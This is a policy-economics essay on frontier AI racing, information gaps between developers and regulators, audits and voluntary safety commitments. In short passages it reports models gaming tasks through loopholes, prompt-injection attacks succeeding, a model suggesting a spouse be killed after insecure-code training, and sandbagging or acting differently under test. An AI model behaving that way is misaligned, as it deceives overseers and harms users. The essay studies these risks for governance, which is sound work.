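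A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps its business and one also wins a prize worth half of the industry's final value. A head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Gan asks how much safety a month of delay must buy before a lab accepts it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. A racing lab accepts another month only if it lowers this total by at least

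Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. If N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%.

The first term contains N because a lab that delays alone reduces only its own third of the danger. If all three labs delay together, each loses one month but gets three times the reduction. The second term is how far a lab falls behind its rivals while it waits. Under a common rule, no lab falls behind and the whole reduction counts, so a month of delay is worth accepting if it lowers the total danger by 0.25%, while a racing lab would need a reduction 33 times as large.

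The table compares several arrangements. The two approximate durations follow from Gan's formula for arrival times.

| Arrangement | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows as much as the common rule would require, and its rivals respond | about 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Three labs race, but each spends 25% of its computing power on safety | about 16 months | 53.6% |
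| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. The calculation therefore estimates how much difference a common rule would make if labs raced at that speed and racing were that dangerous, but it cannot show that either is true.

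Gan also reports a case in which racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe and the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. In this case, a month of delay must achieve about 7 times as much for a racing lab to accept it as it must under the common rule, rather than 33 times as much. Gan's formula implies a takeoff period of about 48 months under the rule. These results still support a common rule, but it reduces the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

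Competition for the prize also explains less of the danger in this case. A racing lab moves too fast partly because it wants the prize and partly because it ignores the risk it imposes on the other labs. Gan removed these two causes one at a time, in both orders, and averaged the results. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule when the assumed probability is 75%, but only 44% when it is 25%. If the probability is below about 12%, labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even with no prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although Gan argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

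The unlimited common rule would also nearly halt capability research, with each lab spending 0.06% of its computing power on it, or 0.72% in the 25% case. Gan's rule maximises the three labs' combined payoff, so it leaves out both the people a catastrophe would kill and the customers who would wait years longer for better models. A government that considered everyone's interests might choose a faster or slower pace.

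Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% and finish about two months later. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. Most of this reduction occurs because the restrained lab itself now poses almost no danger. By Gan's formulas, that lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%, so its shareholders would probably object.

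Gan finds that when one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is large compared with the value of their existing businesses, but speed up if it is small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' encouraging result on credible commitments may therefore not hold in every market.

Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which provides for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. An audit does not change what a lab gains by beating its rivals by a month, so in the model the accord does not slow the race. But if audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. This assumes that labs respond to the extra safety by going faster, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%. If they did not, the probability would fall further.

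Even so, the fall of about 21 percentage points is larger than the 18 points that one lab achieves by nearly stopping. Critics of the accord can fairly cite Gan to argue that audits leave the pressure to race in place, but not that audits are useless. The model also leaves out an auditor who can hold back an unsafe system and so, in effect, impose a speed limit on that lab.

One way to remove the race without limiting any lab's speed is for every lab to publish its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and Gan shows that they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, so they can still get ahead. Immediate publication would also help foreign rivals and, as Anderljung and colleagues warned, people whom regulators cannot reach.

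In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by the labs to keep to a common limit on the pace of research would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Gan suggests that the law should distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting the former would be harmless.

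### When racing stops

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

These answers fit both a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab wants everyone to be careful but would go fast if its rival held back, and a coordination problem, in which a lab is content to be careful as long as its rival is. The two-lab game becomes a coordination problem if the technology is dangerous enough. For example, if the probability of disaster is 40% when one lab goes fast and 60% when both do, going fast against a careful rival yields 48, slightly less than the 49 from caution, so two careful labs have no reason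 to change. But a lab that expects its rival to go fast still does better by going fast, with 20 instead of 12. Mutual caution and mutual speed are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each lab expects of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern when two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The firms can either race or pace themselves by advancing together exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

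For example, suppose that racing instead of pacing adds 20 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth, and that a rival's racing subtracts 15. If both race, each grows 5 points faster than if both pace. When the annual risk of disaster from racing is below 5%, both firms gain enough from racing to accept the danger, and they will not pace forever. Between 5% and 20%, both would prefer that neither race, but a firm that slowed alone would lose 20 points of growth, so racing and pacing are both stable. Above 20%, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does, so perpetual racing is no longer stable.

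Fear of a shared disaster can therefore restrain purely selfish firms, and competition does not always lead to a race. But a risk too small to deter the firms may still be unacceptable to the public. A 4% annual risk of a catastrophe that killed millions would not stop the firms in this example. The firms also have to slow down early enough. If they are already far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing because it would lose too much by pausing long enough for safety to catch up.

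*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe deters no one. In its model, each competitor faces the same risk whatever it does, so the risk cancels out when it decides when to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can lower the risk by slowing down, so the danger does affect its choice. Whether shared danger restrains a real lab therefore depends partly on whether its managers think their own caution would reduce the risk.

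### When knowing a rival's progress helps

Firms can coordinate only if they can see what their rivals are doing, and labs often use their best models internally before anyone outside knows about them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and revealing it. If firms progress twice as fast when racing as when pacing themselves, and the delay is six months, a firm that breaks an agreement to pace gains a lead equal to three months of work at racing speed before its rival can respond.

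When the risk is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. When the risk is low, firms will not agree to pace no matter how much they can see, and when it is high enough, they can pace despite any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside expert who tracks research inside the company, could shorten the delay and so make pacing possible in the middle range. The evaluator would not need to impose penalties, because the rival's response would be sufficient punishment.

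The earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, shows how secrecy can lead to disaster. In its model, a firm that stops developing cannot restart. If each of the two firms sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from going further, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Each keeps going because stopping would freeze its own technology while its rival, unaware that it could safely stop too, continued developing.

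However, faster news about a rival can also prolong the race, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. If both firms wait, neither stops. Both will also race until disaster if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic that will never stop.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had instead concluded that when enmity between competitors was high enough, disaster became more likely as they learned more about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues explain that labs compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut corners to win when they discover they are level. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly guaranteed victory, and it was often safer when luck mattered more.

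Emery and colleagues use the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, as a historical example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. They attribute the government's preference for speed partly to uncertainty about how far Germany's bomb programme had progressed. Better information might have allowed more time for safety, but they note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly losing.

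The models give different results partly because the firms in them know different things about their rivals. In Emery and colleagues' model, competitors learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, so they cannot reward restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace and can respond. A government might be able to provide only the second kind of knowledge by having an inspector confirm to rivals that each lab is within a limit, without telling them how capable its models are.

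### Do real labs behave like this?

Reputation restrains a lab only if the expected loss is larger than the gain from speed. If going fast in the original two-lab game brought a 30% chance of a visible accident that cost the lab 40 in lost business, the expected loss would be 12, less than the 22.2 the lab gains. The accident would have to cost more than 74 to make the lab careful. Reputation therefore works best against failures that are common and easy to trace to one company, and poorly against a disaster that has never happened, especially if customers would blame the whole industry.

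Fear of disaster has a different weakness, which is that it prevents a race only if competitors share it. In the more dangerous version of the game, suppose one lab believes the true probabilities of disaster, 40% and 60%, while the other still believes 11% and 20%. The optimist goes fast whatever its rival does. The pessimist, knowing this, also goes fast, because an expected payoff of 20 is better than 12. One overconfident lab is enough to start a race among companies that would otherwise have held back, so evidence that the average developer worries about safety is only mildly reassuring.

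Premise 3 would gain support if labs cut their testing short when a rival was about to release a similar model and tested longer when they had a clear lead. It would gain further support if labs accepted limits that bind everyone but refused to adopt the same limits alone, and if, when one lab slowed down, the others used most of the opportunity to get ahead. The premise would be doubtful if testing times did not depend on what rivals were doing, or if labs regularly gave up a valuable lead for safety.

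Evidence that competition makes labs rush safety testing is hard to interpret. A lab may spend fewer days on tests because it has automated them, and two labs may speed up at the same time because both have received new chips. The best evidence would come from a rival's surprise release. A researcher could compare the lab's testing plan from the day before with the tests it actually ran, and find out whether it dropped any for lack of time.

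The evidence so far is mostly opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts ranked competition between developers or states among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued. But "catastrophic" included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which are far less severe than the disasters in the race models. With practical countermeasures, the experts' estimate fell to 10% or less. The survey shows that many informed people worry about racing and think it can be reduced, but it does not show that any lab has cut a test short because of a rival.

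The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei are better evidence of how the companies see their position, although executives have a reason to blame competitors for their own company's speed. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run goes against the simplest version of the premise, that no lab ever slows down alone. It conflicts less with Gan's model, which allows for a little restraint when the danger is high enough. The delay may also have put Anthropic at little disadvantage, since it released other models in the same month.

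The models therefore give good reason to expect a race when the reward for arriving first is large, rivals are closely matched, companies consider the danger tolerable, and they have poor information about what the others are doing. The models do not establish how strongly those conditions hold today. Finding out would require dated records of test plans, release decisions and computing use at several competing labs, and nearly all of those records are inside the companies.

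## What developers know that regulators do not

Records that stay inside a company are an example of information asymmetry, in which one party knows facts that matter to another party who cannot observe them. Premise 4 is that outsiders have this problem with frontier developers and so cannot correct the other failures.

Some of the facts regulators lack are hidden characteristics of the product, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Others are hidden actions of the developer, such as how long its staff tested the model, whether managers overruled them, and what the company uses the model for internally. An outsider with access to a model can discover some of its characteristics by experiment, but can't learn that way whether a manager cancelled a test.

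### A market in which buyers cannot recognise safety

George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* explains how a market can collapse when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His example was used cars, whose owners know which ones are faulty ("lemons" in American slang) while buyers do not. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $20,000, with every value equally likely, and buyers value each car at one and a half times as much. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. The same problem arises at any price, so no cars are sold, although every sale could have left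 both sides better off.

A developer chooses how much to spend on safety, unlike a car's owner, who cannot change how well the factory built it. Suppose buyers would pay $30 a month for a model they knew to be safe and $20 for one they knew to be unsafe, and safety costs the developer $4 a month per subscription. If buyers think half of all models are safe but cannot tell which, they will pay at most $25 for any of them. A careful developer and a careless one both charge $25, but the careful one earns $4 less, so every developer has a reason to cut its safety work. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $20. Buyers lose safety that was worth $10 a month to them and would have cost $4 to provide, so society loses $6 a month on every subscription, not counting any harm to third parties.

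Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees and brand names. If a developer promised to pay for any damage, a careless rival could not afford to match the offer, but AI contracts often cap liability instead. Independent tests are another remedy. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task in 0.8% of scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Attackers who hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to process succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's models.

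Buyers can therefore recognise some kinds of safety, but they cannot simply pick the safest company, because Google's results on the two tests were very different. They will also pay mainly for safety that protects them, and a public tracker gives them little reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers.

### When the developer does not know either

Developers are unaware of some dangers too. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that machine learning produces agents whose goals are opaque even to their designers, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model also began suggesting that users who had trouble with their spouses hire an assassin. A law requiring developers to disclose everything they knew would not have revealed this behaviour before someone discovered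 it.

Reducing shared ignorance of this kind takes research, whereas disclosure can correct an information asymmetry. A developer that hides a bad test result creates an asymmetry. If it runs a good test that misses the danger, everyone is equally ignorant. If it never runs the test, nobody knows what the model can do, but the developer knows that it didn't look. With a list of the tests a developer ran, outsiders could judge how much to trust its claim to have found nothing.

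The distinction also affects how a legislature should write a disclosure law. If developers had to report dangerous findings but did not have to test for them, they would have a reason not to test.

### What stays inside the company

Developers learn things at every stage of a model's life that may never reach the public.

| Stage | What the company can know | What usually reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
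| Training | Data sources, computing power, abilities that staff notice along the way | Little about data or computing power |
| Evaluation | Every test, its conditions and failures, and the tests that staff dropped | Selected results, often without enough detail to repeat them |
| Internal deployment | Which systems exist, what they have access to, which safeguards staff have removed | What the company chooses to disclose |
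| Incidents | Near misses as well as actual harm | Events that victims notice or the company reports, sometimes long afterwards |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, measures how much companies publish. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and its risks, and 36 on its distribution and use.

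The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. Most published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

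The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall since 2024 is not a like-for-like comparison. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, raised the standard for several of them, and covered a different mix of companies. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, which is a clearer sign of declining openness.

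The index measures disclosure, not safety. It gives water use as much weight as risk evaluation, so a company could raise its score without telling a safety regulator anything useful. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but IBM may have fewer valuable secrets than a developer competing for the lead.

The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, so large customers might be able to insist on information. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* instead attributes the ranking mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. Wan and colleagues suspect that the major developers want to avoid a very low ranking but see little benefit in a high one, because their scores were so close together.

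### Systems that only the developer uses

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules treat AI systems that a developer uses but does not release: the European Union's AI Act together with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

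Internal systems can be riskier than the products built from the same model. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may give these versions access to confidential code or the ability to modify other systems or start training runs. Some of this is reasonable because the users are employees and the company controls the environment. But an outsider who tests only the public version may be testing the safest one.

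One of the three gaps Kwon and Casper found is what they call scope ambiguity, meaning that it is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. The federal bill would ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not cover a purely internal system. California and New York do require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively".

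The rules are also written as if a product stays the same between assessments. Suppose a company assesses an internal system in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company need not disclose any of the changes separately if it judges each one to be minor. California and New York require a summary of internal risks every quarter. The European code requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material.

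Developers still know more about their systems than regulators do. Neither state has a way to verify the quarterly summaries, which do not have to include the underlying test data. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and even model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York requires large developers to register, so officials there know who the developers are but not which systems they run. Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in both if someone is in imminent danger. These reports cover failures, but not the months of ordinary use that led up to them.

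This study examines legal texts and does not show that any company has exploited the gaps. The European gap may also be smaller than it looks. Kwon and Casper say that developers owe detailed reports only for models they place on the market, but they also cite a passage in the Act under which building a model into an internal system can count as placing it on the market. Developers would then presumably owe reports for internal systems too. Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested.

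If regulators closed the gaps by counting every experiment as deployment, researchers would spend their time on paperwork. Kwon and Casper suggest that obligations could begin when a company relies on a system for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Officials would find it hard to verify either condition. A limit on the total computing power used to run a system would be easier to check, but it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

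### Why deterrence depends on detection

In the original two-lab game, a lab gained 22.2 by going fast whatever its rival did. If an inspector detects fast labs with probability p, a penalty F makes caution the better choice only if

p × F > 22.2

If inspectors detect only one fast lab in four, the penalty must exceed 88.8. If they detect only one in ten, it must exceed 222, more than twice the value of the prize. A penalty that large may be impossible to collect, for the same reason that a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. If courts could collect at most 50, inspectors would have to detect more than 44.4% of fast labs, however large the official penalty.

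Suppose the inspector detects a quarter of fast labs but also wrongly penalises 5% of careful ones. Going fast then raises the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 111 to deter it. A careful lab would expect to lose more than 5.5 to wrongful penalties.

Employees can improve the odds of detection. If inspectors catch one fast lab in four and insiders independently report one in three, together they detect half, and the necessary penalty falls from 88.8 to 44.4. Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. They found no such protection in New York's law, and California's covers only employees responsible for managing the relevant risks. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, add that general California law protects anyone who reports a violation,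 but releasing a dangerous model might not violate any law. They support a federal bill that would protect employees who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger, whether or not it is illegal.

### What an outsider needs to check a claim

The kind of access needed to check a claim depends on the claim. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only query a system and read its output. White-box access covers the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers code, documents and internal test results. Staff interviews can provide information that none of these provides.

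| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Dangerous answers, weak safeguards | Abilities that the auditor's questions do not bring out; everything about the company's conduct |
| Internal records | Whether the company ran its tests and acted on the results | Decisions that nobody wrote down; documents that the company withholds |
| Staff interviews | How people really make decisions, including pressure to cut corners | Facts that staff do not know or are afraid to mention |
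| Model internals | Concealed abilities, and weaknesses that only stronger attacks expose | How the company uses the model |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* favours deeper forms of access, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the necessary minimum because they provide concrete evidence about the system itself. It calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the version and settings that people use and the model does not behave differently during a test.

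In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a company may run many versions of a model, and that changing a filter or adding a tool can make an earlier audit misleading. They want auditors to look for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test, and to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use.

They propose four levels of assurance. A limited audit lasts a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, and read a small number of internal documents. In a moderate audit, which takes longer, they also examine computing records, interview staff in several departments and repeat some of the company's own tests. A high-assurance audit lasts years and gives auditors full access to model internals and the authority to investigate anything. At the highest level, auditors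 continuously verify what the company is doing and could detect deliberate deception.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that limited audits were possible immediately and moderate ones within months, but that the two higher levels were not yet feasible. The two lower levels are better at finding honest mistakes than fraud. They would help a careful company show that it is careful and a disorganised one improve, but they might not detect a lab that was secretly racing. The value of p for deliberate violations could therefore stay low even after audits became routine.

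Miles Brundage, the lead author, is a former OpenAI policy chief who now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that its funders include an AI insurance company and current and former employees of frontier developers. AVERI does not plan to sell audits to large companies, but some of the paper's other authors work for organisations that test AI models and might gain business if audits became common.

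### Keeping secrets from everyone except the inspector

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Training methods are expensive to discover and may be cheap to copy, and anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Publishing everything would help competitors and thieves, but a company can tell an inspector things that it does not tell the public. Winter and Bullock recommend that companies publish information that is not sensitive, so that academics and campaigners can examine it, and report the rest confidentially to a government agency.

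Governments already inspect confidential information in other industries. Kwon and Casper point out that US drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed plans and results before and during clinical trials, well before the drug goes on sale. Bank examiners read confidential loan files, and tax inspectors can demand a company's accounts, but the law generally forbids them to publish what they find. Since trade secrecy does not exempt banks or drug companies from inspection, it is hard to see why it should exempt AI developers.

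Drug, tax and bank regulation are less helpful as guides to how to inspect AI developers. A drug's molecule stays the same after the trial, but a developer may change a model every week. A tax inspector can check a company's figures against records from its bank and customers. An internal AI system leaves fewer records outside the company, although a cloud provider may know how much computing power it used. Bank examiners have long experience of spotting bad loans, but nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI.

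Security is a stronger reason for caution than trade secrecy. A government office that held the secrets of five developers would be a more attractive target than any one of them, and Winter and Bullock think US states generally lack the capacity to handle detailed reports securely. But inspectors do not always need copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI tool could analyse it and give the auditors only a summary. They note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers.

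Reporting to the government need not be a large burden on companies. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced systems report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The estimate leaves out the work of preparing the reports, but the companies did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

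### Can an uninformed government write good rules?

If officials cannot tell what a model can do, they may be unable to write a sensible rule about it. The best policies in the economic models depend on numbers that a government does not have. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal tax requires an estimate of the damage in every sector, and Gan's common rule requires knowing how much each month of delay would improve safety. A real agency would have to get much of that information from the companies it regulated. So even if Premise 4 is true, it could be a reason against government oversight of frontier AI.

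Winter and Bullock, who support some oversight, give examples of lawmakers failing to foresee technical change. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill would have missed one of the most important models of its day, and correcting the threshold would have required another law. In 1992 Congress regulated home taping just before personal computers made most of the rules obsolete. Governments also struggle to hire people who could foresee such changes, because private companies can pay them many times as much.

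They propose that government should acquire information and expertise first and decide on restrictions later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". It includes reporting duties, whistleblower protection, better security standards, and more money and staff for public bodies that test models. It would let an agency define terms such as "frontier model", because an agency can update definitions faster than Congress can. The strategy is radical because governments would spend almost unlimited sums on it, while imposing very little on developers for now.

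Finding out whether a model is dangerous before deciding whether to restrict it can be valuable. Suppose a restriction would cost $10 billion, and there is a 20% chance that a new type of model will cause $40 billion of damage, all of which the restriction would prevent. An official without this information compares a cost of $10 billion with an expected benefit of $8 billion, and does nothing. An official who can find out first will restrict the model only if it is dangerous. That gives a 20% chance of a net saving of $30 billion, so the information is worth $6 billion.

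The information loses value quickly if it arrives late. If half the damage has happened by the time the restriction takes effect, the information is worth only $2 billion. If three-quarters has happened, it is worth nothing, because the restriction would cost as much as it saved.

Speed is a weak point of the strategy. Winter and Bullock say that building capacity takes years, and that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They suggest, among other things, passing rules now that take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability. That would save time later, but legislators would have to choose the event in advance, which requires some of the foresight they supposedly lack.

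Winter and Bullock also argue that the stakes are so high that a 5% chance that a measure helps is enough to justify it. By that reasoning, a 5% chance that a new government power does serious harm should count just as heavily. They partly accept this, and decline to recommend a large expansion of emergency powers because governments could abuse them. Well-informed officials might therefore still lack the power to stop a dangerous release, the problem Anderljung and Korinek identified in 2024.

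Still, the strategy answers much of the objection, because asking for information takes less knowledge than restricting a technology. An official can require a company to hand over all its test results without knowing which ones matter. But the official must decide which companies the duty covers and needs a way to check that the results are complete. Winter and Bullock therefore want independent or government audits as the next step. Their reply is a good defence of reporting duties and inspections, but it doesn't show that officials would know enough to decide which models developers may build.

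Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks AI governance should depend on private mechanisms "just as much, if not more than" on government, Winter and Bullock report. Under his proposal, private bodies would oversee developers, and a public office would ensure that those bodies were competent. These bodies could update their standards faster than an agency and would find it easier to use developers' expertise. But Ball has also called transparency measures a common-sense part of AI regulation, according to a Stanford article that Writing Partners (2026) republished.

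Officials would then need to know less about AI models, but they would need to know whether each private body was doing its job, and that work is another hidden action. If developers could choose and pay their own overseers, lenient overseers would attract more business. Brundage and colleagues address the same problem with auditors. They propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a supervisory body that could withdraw accreditation.

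A law can also avoid prescribing technical details without handing oversight to private bodies. It can require each developer to write a safety plan and follow it, but let the developer choose the tests. To check whether a company followed its plan, an inspector needs records and honest witnesses more than a deep understanding of AI. But a company could write a weak plan and follow it. Kwon and Casper note that the European code lets developers define how much risk is acceptable, within limits that the Act sets. To challenge a weak plan, an inspector would have to know what a good one looks like, and could learn much of that by comparing several developers' confidential plans and test results.

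## Whether companies have kept their voluntary safety promises

A safety plan that a company writes for itself is one kind of voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no safety law requires the company to make or keep. Premise 5 is that such promises do not fill the gap left by markets, courts and poorly informed officials. Broken promises would support this premise, but so would promises that are kept but require very little, and promises that companies withdraw once keeping them becomes expensive.

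### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and audio, to publish what their models can and cannot do, to study risks to society, and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

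Where these promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). A company slightly behind the leader could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4, then one of the best available, without promising to red-team it. In September the White House extended the promises to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

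In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including xAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They each promised to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) notes that the deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that the major US developers promised world leaders that they would follow their frameworks as well as publish them. But each company chose its own danger thresholds and safeguards, so it could keep the promise by writing a weak framework and following it.

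The third round was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor are each to check these controls and report to a committee of the company's board, which is to make sure that the company fixes any problems. CNA reports that in December the companies also agreed to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

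The Accord's regular outside audits go beyond what companies promised in 2023 or 2024, but its four layers of control include no duty to publish the auditor's findings and no level of danger at which a company must stop. The government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

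| Promises | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody in particular, because the White House set up no monitoring | No stated penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Mainly the company itself | No stated penalty, but California can now fine a large developer that violates its own published framework |
| White House Accord, 2026 | An auditor that the company selects, and its own board | No stated penalty, though a federal agency might sue |

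California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 works out at about $90 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals roughly 16 minutes of revenue. The loss of trust from being found to have broken the law might hurt the company much more than the fine.

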